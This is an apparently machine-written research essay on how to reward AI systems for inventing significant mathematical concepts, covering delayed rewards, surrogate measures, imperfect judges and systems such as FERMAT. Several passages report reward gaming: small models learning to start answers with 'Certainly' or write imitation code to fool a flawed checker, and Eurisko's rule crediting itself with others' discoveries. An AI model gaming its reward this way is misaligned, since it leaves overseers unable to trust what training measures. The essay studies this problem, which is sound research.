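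Leaving out AI use altogether would be odd, because if AI systems used a new concept to design a medicine, patients would benefit even if no person had learned the concept. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves accept that a theorem without a readable proof can be valuable because of what it helps to prove. So even someone who thinks that only human aims matter could count AI use as a means to something people want.

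People and AI systems may also benefit from different concepts. Thurston remarked that the word "group" replaced a long phrase about systems of substitutions. He wrote that the word may not have given experts any new insight, but it made their insights much easier to communicate. A system that can easily handle the long phrase gains less from the short word. Alexander Grothendieck complained that forcing groupoids into groups can produce a mess of formulas that "no one dares to write down", but a computer would write them down. A reward based on AI use could therefore undervalue concepts that people need, and favour others that people would struggle to learn.

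A program could quickly measure AI uptake by counting how often later proofs use a definition, but those counts would be weaker evidence than they look. Researchers with different training and different problems separately invented groupoids and their relatives, which was evidence that the concepts were significant. A thousand copies of one model have learned from the same data and the same reward, so if they all choose the same definition, their agreement may be little more evidence than one copy's choice.

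## What theory says about learning from late or hidden value

If developers have decided whose use of a concept counts, they could let a model publish its definitions and reward it decades later for the ones that people adopted. This reward would measure significance directly, but the model would learn almost nothing from it.

### Why a late reward teaches so little

Outcomes would arrive too slowly to train a model. If each outcome took 39 years, the time from Galois's submission to Jordan's treatise, two training steps would take 78 years, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed 10,400 steps. A laboratory could publish thousands of definitions at once, but it would still have to wait 39 years before it could use the outcomes to improve the model.

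By then many other people would have influenced each outcome, as Galois's successors did. Researchers call the problem of dividing a reward among its causes *credit assignment*. Suppose definition A leads to one more paper on average than definition B, but luck and other people's work give each count a standard deviation of 10. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take about 800 independent histories of each definition, but we can observe only one of each.

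RLVR reinforces a model's own attempts, but developers would have replaced the model many times before the value of its definition was known. Later models could study the record of the attempt only as they study any other history.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, analyse the two standard ways of learning from delayed rewards. Monte Carlo learning waits until an episode ends and averages the final rewards, so everything that happens after an action adds noise, as in the example of the two definitions. Temporal-difference learning starts earlier. It trains a *value function*, which predicts the eventual reward from the current situation, and moves each prediction towards the prediction made one step later. If no reward arrives before the end, the rule is

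new estimate = old estimate + η × (next estimate − old estimate),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the value function gives a new definition a 1% chance of becoming important, and gives a definition that strangers have used in their own proofs a 30% chance. Two years later, strangers start using the new definition. With η = 0.1, the estimate for new definitions of that kind rises to 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.01), or 3.9%. Training can then favour the next such definition immediately, decades before anyone knows whether the first one mattered.

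The 30% has to come from older definitions whose success or failure is already known. If the figure is wrong, the rule passes the error back to the new definitions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to remove such a bias grows exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

Their own method trains a network to predict the final reward from a completed episode, then credits each step with the change it made to the prediction. If the predicted chance of importance rose from 1% to 4% at the line that introduces a definition, that line would earn 0.03 and the routine algebra around it would earn roughly nothing. This credit would be much finer than that of basic GRPO, which is the same for every step. The method learned far faster than competing methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and raised scores on Atari games,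 though these games are short and a computer can play them repeatedly.

For mathematics, the training data would show past definitions as they looked when new, how they developed, and whether they eventually succeeded. It would have to include failures, because a network trained only on successful definitions would learn to predict success for every definition.

### When an early measure can replace the outcome

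Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can't wait to see how long patients live, so they measure tumour size instead. *Informed decision‐making* explains that in 1989 Ross Prentice required a test for an effect on such a substitute, or surrogate, to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main condition is that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better.

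Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend this to several early measures at once. Let W be the treatment, S the early measures, X the background facts and Y the late outcome. Prentice's condition, surrogacy, becomes

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X).

If W is a new definition, Y might be its use after 40 years, and S might include how many existing proofs it shortens and how many people use it in the first year. Surrogacy then requires that any two definitions with the same early measures and background have the same long-run prospects.

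Early uptake alone fails this condition badly. In 1840 Galois's memoir and many worthless manuscripts all had almost no uptake, but they differed in their contents. The early measures would therefore have to cover the contents too, for example by recording whether the work settles a known question.

Athey and colleagues add a condition they call comparability, which requires the relation between early measures and outcomes to be the same in the new cases as in the old ones that supplied the data. If both conditions hold, and the comparison between treatments is fair, one can use the old cases to predict Y from S and X, and treat this prediction, called the surrogate index, as the outcome. Suppose that among old definitions, each proof shortened in the first year was associated with 2 extra uses after 40 years, and each field entered was associated with 30. A new definition that shortened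 10 proofs and entered two fields would have a surrogate index 80 higher than one that did neither.

The method has worked well for job training. Athey and colleagues hid the long-term results of a programme in Riverside, California, and predicted its effect using data from three other places. Their prediction from six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records came close to the effect measured over nine years. For employment, the estimate also had a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on actual nine-year outcomes. When surrogacy holds, the prediction leaves out later luck unrelated to the programme, so a good proxy can be a better training signal than the outcome itself.

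How early measures are combined also matters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a rule for choosing which newspaper subscribers should get discounts worked when researchers optimised a surrogate index for 18-month revenue, but optimising revenue from the first six months did not detectably beat the existing practice.

Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with the data the method needs, because the new cases have no outcomes yet and the old cases don't record the treatment. They can check these assumptions only where they later obtain the missing data, as in Riverside. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have passed such checks. Historians could help build one for old definitions, but it would offer little assurance that the same measures work for definitions AI systems write to score well on them.

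Athey and colleagues give an advertising example of that danger. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, so an advertiser might use clicks as the surrogate, but clickbait brings many clicks and no purchases. Likewise, the number of proofs a definition shortens might predict its importance when people write definitions to understand something, but a model could raise that number by giving a short name to any long phrase that recurs. Adding measures that are hard to raise together would reduce this bias, just as measuring time spent on the advertiser's website helps to expose clickbait.

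A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this *surrogate paradox*. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial then found that patients on the drugs died more often.

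### A perfect checker and a hidden set of valuable statements

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, ask what a system can guarantee when it has a perfect proof checker and examples of valuable mathematics, but is never told when a valid statement is worthless. In their model, the checker recognises a set F of valid statements, and a smaller set H within F contains the valuable ones. The system has a list of candidates for H but doesn't know which one is right. It sees some or all of H in the literature, one statement at a time, and after each it must produce a new statement. Each statement it produces is false, trivial (valid but not valuable) or valuable.

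Trivial statements are easy to make. A short script by Li and colleagues produced and verified an equation that contains the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function but reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

Their simplest theorem supports the critics of RLVR. If two candidates for H lie inside the same F, the checker gives the same answers whichever is right, so only the examples can help the system choose between them. Once F is known, the checker makes it no easier for the system to produce exactly the valuable statements that the literature has not yet shown.

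The checker does help with a less demanding goal, which is to produce every valuable statement and no false ones. A system with a checker can do this by listing every valid statement, and Li and colleagues construct a case in which no system without a checker can do it. The checker replaces false output with trivial output but doesn't reduce the total amount of worthless output.

The central theorem concerns how much unrecorded value a system can find. Suppose the valid statements are the natural numbers and there are two possible worlds. In the large world, all even numbers are valuable. In the small world, only every third even number is (4, 10, 16 and so on). In both worlds the literature lists only the numbers that are valuable in the small world, in some order, so the system can't tell which world it is in.

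The system gets credit for a number only if it produces that number before it appears in the literature. In the worst case, half of the numbers on the literature's list appear there first, leaving the system with half of a third, or one sixth, of the even numbers. To find more value in the large world, the system must also try the other even numbers, which are trivial in the small world. A system limited to finitely many trivial outputs must eventually stop trying them, so it gets one sixth of the value in the large world. One that never stops eventually reaches them all, for a total of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. In general, if the literature records a share α of the value, the best guarantees are α/2 with the limit and 1 − α/2 without it.

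These attempts can become arbitrarily rare, as long as they never stop. Li and colleagues' best system makes them only at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), so at most 1,000 (0.1%) of its first million outputs are trivial.

The abstract calls the endless stream of trivia "a provable necessity", but the theorem shows only that a system that guarantees more than α/2 must produce infinitely many trivial statements in at least one possible world. In the example, that is the small world, where the literature would have recorded everything of value anyway. In the large world, the same system produces no trivia, because every even number it tries is valuable. A system therefore risks producing trivia if it keeps searching when it can't tell whether anything valuable is left to find.

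Whether a system must produce endless trivia depends on how the candidates are arranged. Li and colleagues also describe a structured family in which a single informative example rules out the smaller candidates. If every valuable statement eventually appears in the literature, a system can learn that family without producing endless trivia.

Li and colleagues say that their theorems concern guarantees in the limit and don't measure any existing system. Nobody knows α for real mathematics, and the model leaves value undefined. It also makes several assumptions that matter for a reward:

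- A discovery counts however late it comes, even after more steps than any computer could run.
- Each statement is either valuable or not, and its status never changes, so later users can't make it valuable.
- Everything in the literature is valuable.
- The literature may reveal its contents in the least helpful order, and the guarantee must hold even then.

The main reason a proxy might still work is that the theorems assume the worst case. Actual mathematics may contain statistical clues to value, and a judge that is usually right could be useful without any guarantee. The model also deals with statements, whereas a new definition can change which statements people can write down. Li and colleagues remark that if value means use, it lies in the future, so a model can capture it only through examples of what people have already adopted. This supports training a judge on examples, but the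 theorems don't show how good such a judge would be.

### One significant idea in ten thousand

If significant ideas are rare enough, even a judge that seems excellent will pass mostly insignificant ones. Suppose 1 idea in 10,000 is significant, and a judge passes 90% of the significant ideas and 5% of the rest. For a million ideas, the results are as follows.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
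|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Ideas the judge passes | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 ideas that pass are significant. This is 18 times better than picking at random, but a mathematician reading the passed ideas would find about one significant idea in every 556. For half of the passed ideas to be significant, the judge could pass at most about 0.009% of the insignificant ones.

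More judges could help a great deal if their errors were independent. With a second judge of the same quality, about 3% of the ideas that both pass would be significant. The figure would be 37% with three judges and 91% with four, although requiring all four to pass an idea would exclude about a third of the significant ones. But judges trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes were identical, the figure would stay at 0.18% however many judges there were.

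A judge too unreliable to choose what people should read might still be good enough for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a checker that makes random errors. They find that the direction of learning depends only on

J = (share of good attempts passed) − (share of bad attempts passed).

Bad attempts gradually die out if J is positive, with errors only slowing the process, but they take over if J is negative. The team confirmed the boundary at zero by corrupting the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python. The judge in the example has J = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), errors multiply the training signal by J, so 85% of the signal would remain with this judge.

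The rarity of significant ideas is still a problem. If one in 10,000 of the model's attempts contains a significant idea, a group of 16 attempts includes one only 0.16% of the time. In a group without any, the judge wrongly passes at least one attempt 56% of the time, and the update reinforces whatever passed. Random errors cancel out over many groups because they don't favour any particular kind of attempt.

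### When the judge's mistakes follow a pattern

Few judges make random mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific flaws into the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker passed anything containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it, mostly went on doing real arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

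The initial error rate did not predict these results. A flaw that the model rarely triggered at first could still ruin training, because training made the model trigger it often. A judge of significance that overrated very general definitions would probably teach a model to generalise everything. The harm would depend on whether empty generalisations displaced useful work.

Not every flaw grows in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with software tests that had naturally occurring gaps. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training, although nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs. But such tests check directly, if imperfectly, whether a program works, while a judge of significance has to rely on indirect signs.

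### Why harder optimisation can make things worse

People often sum up the danger as Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs and the reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Reward |
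|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's ordinary output, far above the correlations between referees' scores and later citations. But the worst output has the highest reward. If we draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest reward, we optimise harder as we draw more.

| Outputs drawn | Average reward of the one kept | Average true quality |
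|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Heavy optimisation finds C, which was too rare at first to affect the correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because it appears only when optimisation reaches unusual outputs. In the milder, regressional form, the top-scoring output owes its score partly to luck, so it is worse than the score suggests, though it may still be the best choice.

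An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline. A reward that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Errors do harm when they favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of selecting for high reward depends heavily on how common large errors are. They model the reward as true value plus an independent error, and keep only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If very large errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, the average true value of the remaining outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If large errors are more common (a heavy tail) and extreme true values are much rarer, a very high reward almost always signals a large error, and the average true value falls back to what it was before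 selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, among the top scores, higher rewards can even go with lower value.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and mostly found no sign of heavy tails. That is mildly encouraging, but they doubt that errors are independent of value. They tested the models on random tokens and ordinary generated text, but a judge's largest errors may well concern ideas unlike anything in its training data, such as new concepts.

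More data about past successes raises the limit on what optimisation can achieve, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove that the average gain in true value is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the task at hand. If every response is relevant, 300 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Once K exceeds the logarithm, pushing the model further can't raise this limit and risks a decline.

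In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain followed the predicted curve closely, though the "true" value was a large reward model's score. The theorem assumes that values follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for mathematics if a few concepts matter enormously. It also assumes that each response's value is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. A judge of new concepts would have to generalise to such responses, which is impossible under this assumption.

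A natural response is to optimise the proxy only a little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this by proving that even a proxy carrying little information about the true goal can improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the same proxy causes a catastrophe.

But developers also need to know when to stop optimising. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. They could locate the peak because a second reward model, standing in for human judgement, scored the outputs at once. Developers training a model to produce significant concepts would see the average reward climb, as in the middle column of the table, but might have to wait decades for the figures in the last column.

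## Systems rewarded for forming concepts

A program that invents definitions must choose which ones to develop long before anybody else can use them. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, each using a formula or a set of rules as a proxy for significance. Most have worked in elementary mathematics, where we already know which concepts turned out to matter and can compare them with what the program found.

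### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1977) explored elementary set theory and number theory with 243 rules of thumb. One rule was to examine the extreme cases of any interesting function. For the function that counts a number's divisors, these cases include the primes, which have exactly two divisors. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also write new rules, and it scored each rule by its past successes. Lenat reported that one new rule reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

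Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It looked for inequalities between numerical properties that held for every graph in its collection. It kept a new inequality only if, for at least one of those graphs, it gave a tighter bound than every conjecture already on the list. This rule removes conjectures that add nothing to earlier ones, but those that remain can still be false or dull.

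HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of production rules and ranked them with hand-written measures. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, re-created five of these measures:

- novelty, based on how many other concepts have the same examples;
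- parsimony, which is higher for concepts with fewer inputs;
- productivity, the share of all concepts that the program built using this one;
- applicability, the share of known cases that are examples of the concept;
- comprehensibility, which is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept.

Productivity is the only one of the five that measures uptake, and every new concept starts with a productivity of zero.

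### Learning what to find interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to learn its own measure of what is interesting. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. The state is a graph of the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links from each item to those built from it. At each step, the program builds a definition, states a conjecture, or uses an automatic prover to try to settle one. For number theory, the prover is Z3, with a limit of two seconds per conjecture.

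Nine rules build definitions and four produce conjectures. Starting from zero, equality and the successor function (which adds one), the definition rules can define the primes as follows.

1. Repeating the successor function gives addition.
2. Repeating addition gives multiplication.
3. Asking whether some whole number times k equals n gives divisibility.
4. Counting the numbers that divide n gives the number of divisors.
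5. Requiring that count to be 2 gives the primes.

The reward is 1 if an action produces an item on a fixed list and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures, most of them from an introductory textbook. The items range from simple facts about divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 items about the finite field with 27 elements, a number system of the kind Galois introduced in 1830.

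Most actions earn no reward, so the program is guided between rewards by the measure of interest, a short piece of Python code that scores an item using the current graph. The code can use features such as the number of steps needed to construct the item, the number of items built from it, and its known examples. At each move, the program samples some definitions, favouring those with high scores. It then tries out possible actions on them, scores the results and samples one, again favouring high scores.

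Tsoukalas and colleagues used artificial evolution to search for good measures. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, read some of the best measures so far and wrote new ones. Each new measure guided 16 runs, and the measures that led to the most listed items were the most likely to serve as examples in later rounds. In the team's own method, EvoAbstract, a language model also extracted useful pieces of code from successful measures every eight rounds and stored them for reuse. Without that step, the method is a version of FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary program.

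The table gives the average number of listed items found in a one-minute run.

| Measure guiding the search | From zero and successor | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
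| Written by GPT-4o without evolution, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

In two of the three settings, FunSearch's measures found more than twice as many items as the best hand-written measure. The stored pieces of code added little. EvoAbstract did worse than FunSearch in two settings, and its lead of 1.57 in the third is small next to a standard deviation of 10.5 across its four runs. It improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the language model produces less varied code once it has earlier code to draw on.

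One of GPT-4o's measures performed poorly. It gave high scores to items with long constructions and many links, and the runs it guided produced increasingly convoluted objects. Comprehensibility, which gives high scores to short constructions, was the best of HR's measures, but the list may favour it because the concepts in an introductory textbook usually take few steps to build. The result for novelty is hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, gives a concept a higher score when more concepts share its examples, which is the reverse of novelty.

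The best average, 23.98, is only about 13% of the list, and the list repeats some ideas so that different routes to them count. The program rarely found the listed conjectures. By the time it reached the primes, its graph had grown so large that it seldom did anything useful with them.

### Hindsight in the reward

FERMAT can reward a valuable concept only if people have already recognised it. An equivalent list from 1831 would not have included the concept of a group, so a program that invented groups would have received no reward for them.

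The measure of interest depends less on hindsight because it scores a definition using only the graph at that moment, not the list. Developers could therefore apply it to a definition nobody has seen before. This is the same approach as the surrogate index, which uses the known outcomes of old cases to build a formula for new ones.

We don't yet know whether the formula works on new cases, because Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same list to select their measures and to score them, each time by how well they found its items. A stricter test would be to hide half the list during evolution and count how many of the hidden items the final measure leads to. Another would be to evolve a measure on number theory and try it on finite fields.

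Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, used no list of past successes. They had GPT Pro propose 20 conjectures and rate each out of ten for foundationality (whether it concerns basic structure), novelty and potential significance. They then checked that each was a well-formed statement in Lean and that two automatic tools could not immediately prove it. All 20 passed, including two that had scored 2 on every criterion, one of them titled "Three Direction Conjecture List".

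The Lean statements printed in the paper suggest why everything passed. Each is a claim that any object with certain named properties stands in a certain named relation, but the names are labels with no mathematical content for the tools to use. The same model both proposed and rated the conjectures, and the team didn't compare its ratings with mathematicians' judgements. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the three criteria identify significant conjectures.

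### Paying for compression

Sanderson's suggestion on the Dwarkesh Podcast, to reward the smallness of the concepts in a proof, needs no list either. He hoped it would capture Galois's instinct that he was on to something, which a reward for solved problems misses. One way to make the idea precise is to pay a definition for the length it saves across all proofs, minus its own length:

reward = (number of uses) × (symbols saved per use) − (length of the definition).

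Suppose a definition is 20 symbols long and saves 5 symbols each time a proof uses it. It breaks even at four uses.

| Uses | Symbols saved | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,980 |

If the first proof uses the definition twice, the reward that day is −10, and the model would have scored higher by writing the proof out in full. The definition of a group was in a similar position in 1831, when only savings within a single memoir could offset its length. A reward for short proofs would probably have favoured Abel's direct argument.

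Developers could instead score a definition by its expected reward over all future proofs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody uses the definition again and a 10% chance that it reaches 1,000 uses. The expected reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 4,980 = 489, so the definition is well worth keeping even though it will probably never be used again. But this turns the question of significance into a forecast of how often people or programs will use the definition, and developers still need a way to estimate probabilities like the 10% assumed here.

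Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, try to judge a theorem's value without waiting for later proofs. They score a library of theorems higher when it takes fewer bits to write down and when more provable statements follow from it in a few steps, including statements nobody has proved yet. A new theorem could therefore score well immediately. Merging many theorems into one long statement would not improve the score, because the merged statement takes about as many bits as the separate ones.

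Nobody can list every provable statement, so developers would have to use a sample, and their choice of sample would determine which theorems look useful. A sample full of disguised versions of 1 + 1 = 2, like the equations that Li and colleagues' script produced, would favour theorems that prove trivia. Bengio and Whitammer suggest a related test that avoids some of this difficulty by training a model on part of Mathlib and measuring how well it predicts whether statements outside that part are provable.

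### What compression looks like in Mathlib

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressibility separates the mathematics people value from the far larger body of valid deductions. Its model is place notation. Writing 365 as a row of ones takes 365 symbols, but with shorthands for ten and a hundred it takes only 3 + 6 + 5 = 14. A few shorthands are enough because only the total matters. For strings whose symbol order matters, the paper proves that even a fairly large stock of shorthands can't shorten every long string by more than a constant factor.

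They then measured roughly 460,000 elements of Mathlib from October 2025. An element typically takes 50 to 120 tokens to write, however many layers of earlier definitions and theorems it builds on. When every reference is replaced by what it stands for, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest element expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols. This pattern fits the place-notation model and not the model in which order matters.

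The measurements show that human mathematics is highly compressible, but not that compressibility makes mathematics valuable, because the team did not compare it with a worthless library, which could also be highly compressible. For example, a library could define x₁ as the pair (x₀, x₀), x₂ as the pair (x₁, x₁), and so on. Each definition is a few symbols long, yet x₃₀₀ expands to about 10⁹⁰ copies of x₀.

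Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores for guiding AI systems. The first, "taste", divides an element's fully expanded length by its written length. The pointless x₃₀₀ would have an enormous score. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the measure could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake. The second, "interest", divides the length of a proof by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem would score highly because its statement fits on one line and its proof is huge.

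The interest score has a loophole, which its creators describe. One example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. A short description can specify an enormous k, but the proof must be at least about √k symbols long, whatever definitions one adds. This produces endless theorems with very high scores that few mathematicians would care about individually. The score also gives zero to any element without a proof or defining expression, which includes structures such as the one Mathlib uses to define a group.

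They also suggest a refinement based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An imagined reader keeps moving from an element to one of the elements it uses, and sometimes jumps to a highly compressed element elsewhere. If the reader visits an element often, it supports a lot of other mathematics. This would help identify the foundations of an existing library, but the reader would reach a new definition only by jumping, because nothing depends on it yet.

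The team found little compression when they counted only definition-like elements as shorthands, leaving out lemmas and theorems. This complicates any attempt to reward definitions in particular. They say that such measures have yet to be systematically compared with people's judgements of what is interesting.

### Forecasting further progress

A compression reward has another practical problem, which is that one learns how much an idea compresses only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They imagine a search for ever shorter descriptions of some data, in which the shortest description found so far stays the same length for a while and then suddenly drops. They prove that, under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the chance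 of another drop is roughly

2^(−stagnation),

where stagnation is the extra complexity, in bits, that the search has explored since the last drop. Ten bits without progress cut the chance by a factor of about 1,000. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter.

The theorem involves running times far beyond any real computer, so the researchers also ran every short program in three very simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs. Recent progress again predicted further progress. A designer could therefore have an AI mathematician favour whichever idea has most recently produced progress when choosing what to work on next.

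A system following this rule would have abandoned Prout's hypothesis long before the discovery of isotopes, because chemists spent most of a century measuring atomic weights without making it work. Galois's memoir would have fared better despite its long neglect, because the rule measures stagnation by effort spent without progress, and hardly anyone worked on the memoir between 1832 and 1843. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter more in subjects with many layers of structure than it did in their tests.

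### Libraries that extend themselves

Sanderson's idea is a program that endlessly extends its own copy of Mathlib, producing the missing later proofs by machine. It would add a definition, attempt many theorems, and keep the definition if enough proofs used it. Suppose a prover works through 10,000 statements a day and uses the 20-symbol definition once in every 500. The definition would then reach the four uses it needs to break even in under five hours.

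Such a library would also make the test repeatable. A laboratory could copy its library 1,600 times and add one of two similar definitions to half the copies and the other to the rest, which would give 800 independent histories of each. It could then compare how many theorems the provers establish with the same amount of computing. This comparison would be better evidence than a count of uses, because a prover may use a definition merely because it is there.

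However, no amount of computing time would reproduce all the evidence for group theory. The discovery of the omega-minus particle required an accelerator as well as theorems about SU(3). Even within mathematics, someone or something has to choose which statements the provers attempt. If they attempted only the problems of 1831, groups would earn credit for settling which equations are solvable, but not for their uses in subjects that nobody had yet invented.

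Existing systems do parts of this job, mostly with lemmas, the small theorems that help to prove larger ones. LEGO-Prover, an early system, built up a library of lemmas to reuse. According to *DreamProver* (2026), a later analysis found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover reused its lemmas effectively, or that the library helped after controlling for computing budgets. The DreamProver system repeatedly generalises, merges and prunes its lemmas, and keeps the resulting library from one problem to the next. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that looks for "folklore" lemmas, facts that mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib lacks.

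*CausalSmith* (2026) describes a system closer to Sanderson's proposal. It works in causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. Its Lean library has 8,179 declarations, and AI agents draft most of the material. When a run produces a lemma that looks reusable and passes the checks, the system adds it to the library for later runs. But people still choose the concepts, because they set the library's scope, design its structure and settle the definitions that later theorems rely on.

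*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of machine-written Lean code, suggests a reason for this division of labour. It reports that definitions are the most important thing to get right and that the AI agent struggled with them most. Some of the agent's definitions were superfluous, and some made it harder for users to reach the function they needed. The review also observes that a well-designed library stays small but includes some lemmas that nobody needs yet but somebody will need later. A system that prunes whatever nobody has used yet would delete those lemmas.

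### Who is doing the reusing

The same review points out that a surplus of specific lemmas and definitions can suit a machine, because an agent can search thousands of near-duplicates for the one it needs. People need a smaller and more deliberate selection. Machines could therefore use a definition often in a library that no person would want to learn.

In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) compared how people and AI agents develop a library. They took the histories of nine large collaborations in Lean, with more than 6,000 saved steps. At each step, they gave an agent the project as it stood, told it to take the next step, and compared the result with what the human contributors had done. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In the table, "Definitions" includes lemmas and theorems.

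| | People | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions with a marked gap | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Modifications unconnected to others in the same step | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Definitions added | 10,618 | 4,640 | 1,974 | 2,056 |
| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

A marked gap is a place where the author has written "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof. The agents mostly filled these gaps one at a time and almost never deleted anything. They worked less often than people did on the densely connected middle of a project and on statements to which a language model assigned low probability. They tended to work on low-probability proofs, which they rewrote in more predictable forms.

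These habits would distort a reward based on reuse. A new concept often shows its value when people return to established parts of a subject and replace old statements with versions that use the concept. Agents that only fill gaps would rarely use such a concept, and would more often use definitions that fit the existing gaps. The agents had only a minimal instruction, though, and nobody had trained them to reorganise a library. Newer models or a reward for reorganising might produce different habits.

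Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a more lasting reason why a concept's value can differ between people and machines. What is worth learning depends on what the learner already knows and how it learns, and people and AI systems differ in both. A definition that teaches a person a great deal may teach a model nothing, and what is worth learning for the model changes with every round of training.

In their essay, Bengio and Whitammer suspect that people have to invent abstractions because they can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. They suggest testing a machine under the same restriction, so that each step of a proof may combine only a few earlier statements. This might narrow the gap, because a prover with that limit would gain from a compact concept for much the same reason that a person does. Its reuse of the concept would then be better evidence of the concept's value to people.

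## What mathematicians single out, and whether it can be predicted

Counting how often AI provers reuse a definition shows what helps provers. Mathematicians give more direct evidence of what they value when they name a theorem, put it on a list of landmarks, or state it in a paper's introduction and leave the lemmas for later. If a program could predict these choices from a theorem and its proof, before anyone had used the theorem, its prediction could serve as a reward. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether such predictions are possible.

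### Marked, listed and named theorems

The main data are 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand for Mathlib. Gangloff looked at three ways in which people single out a theorem:

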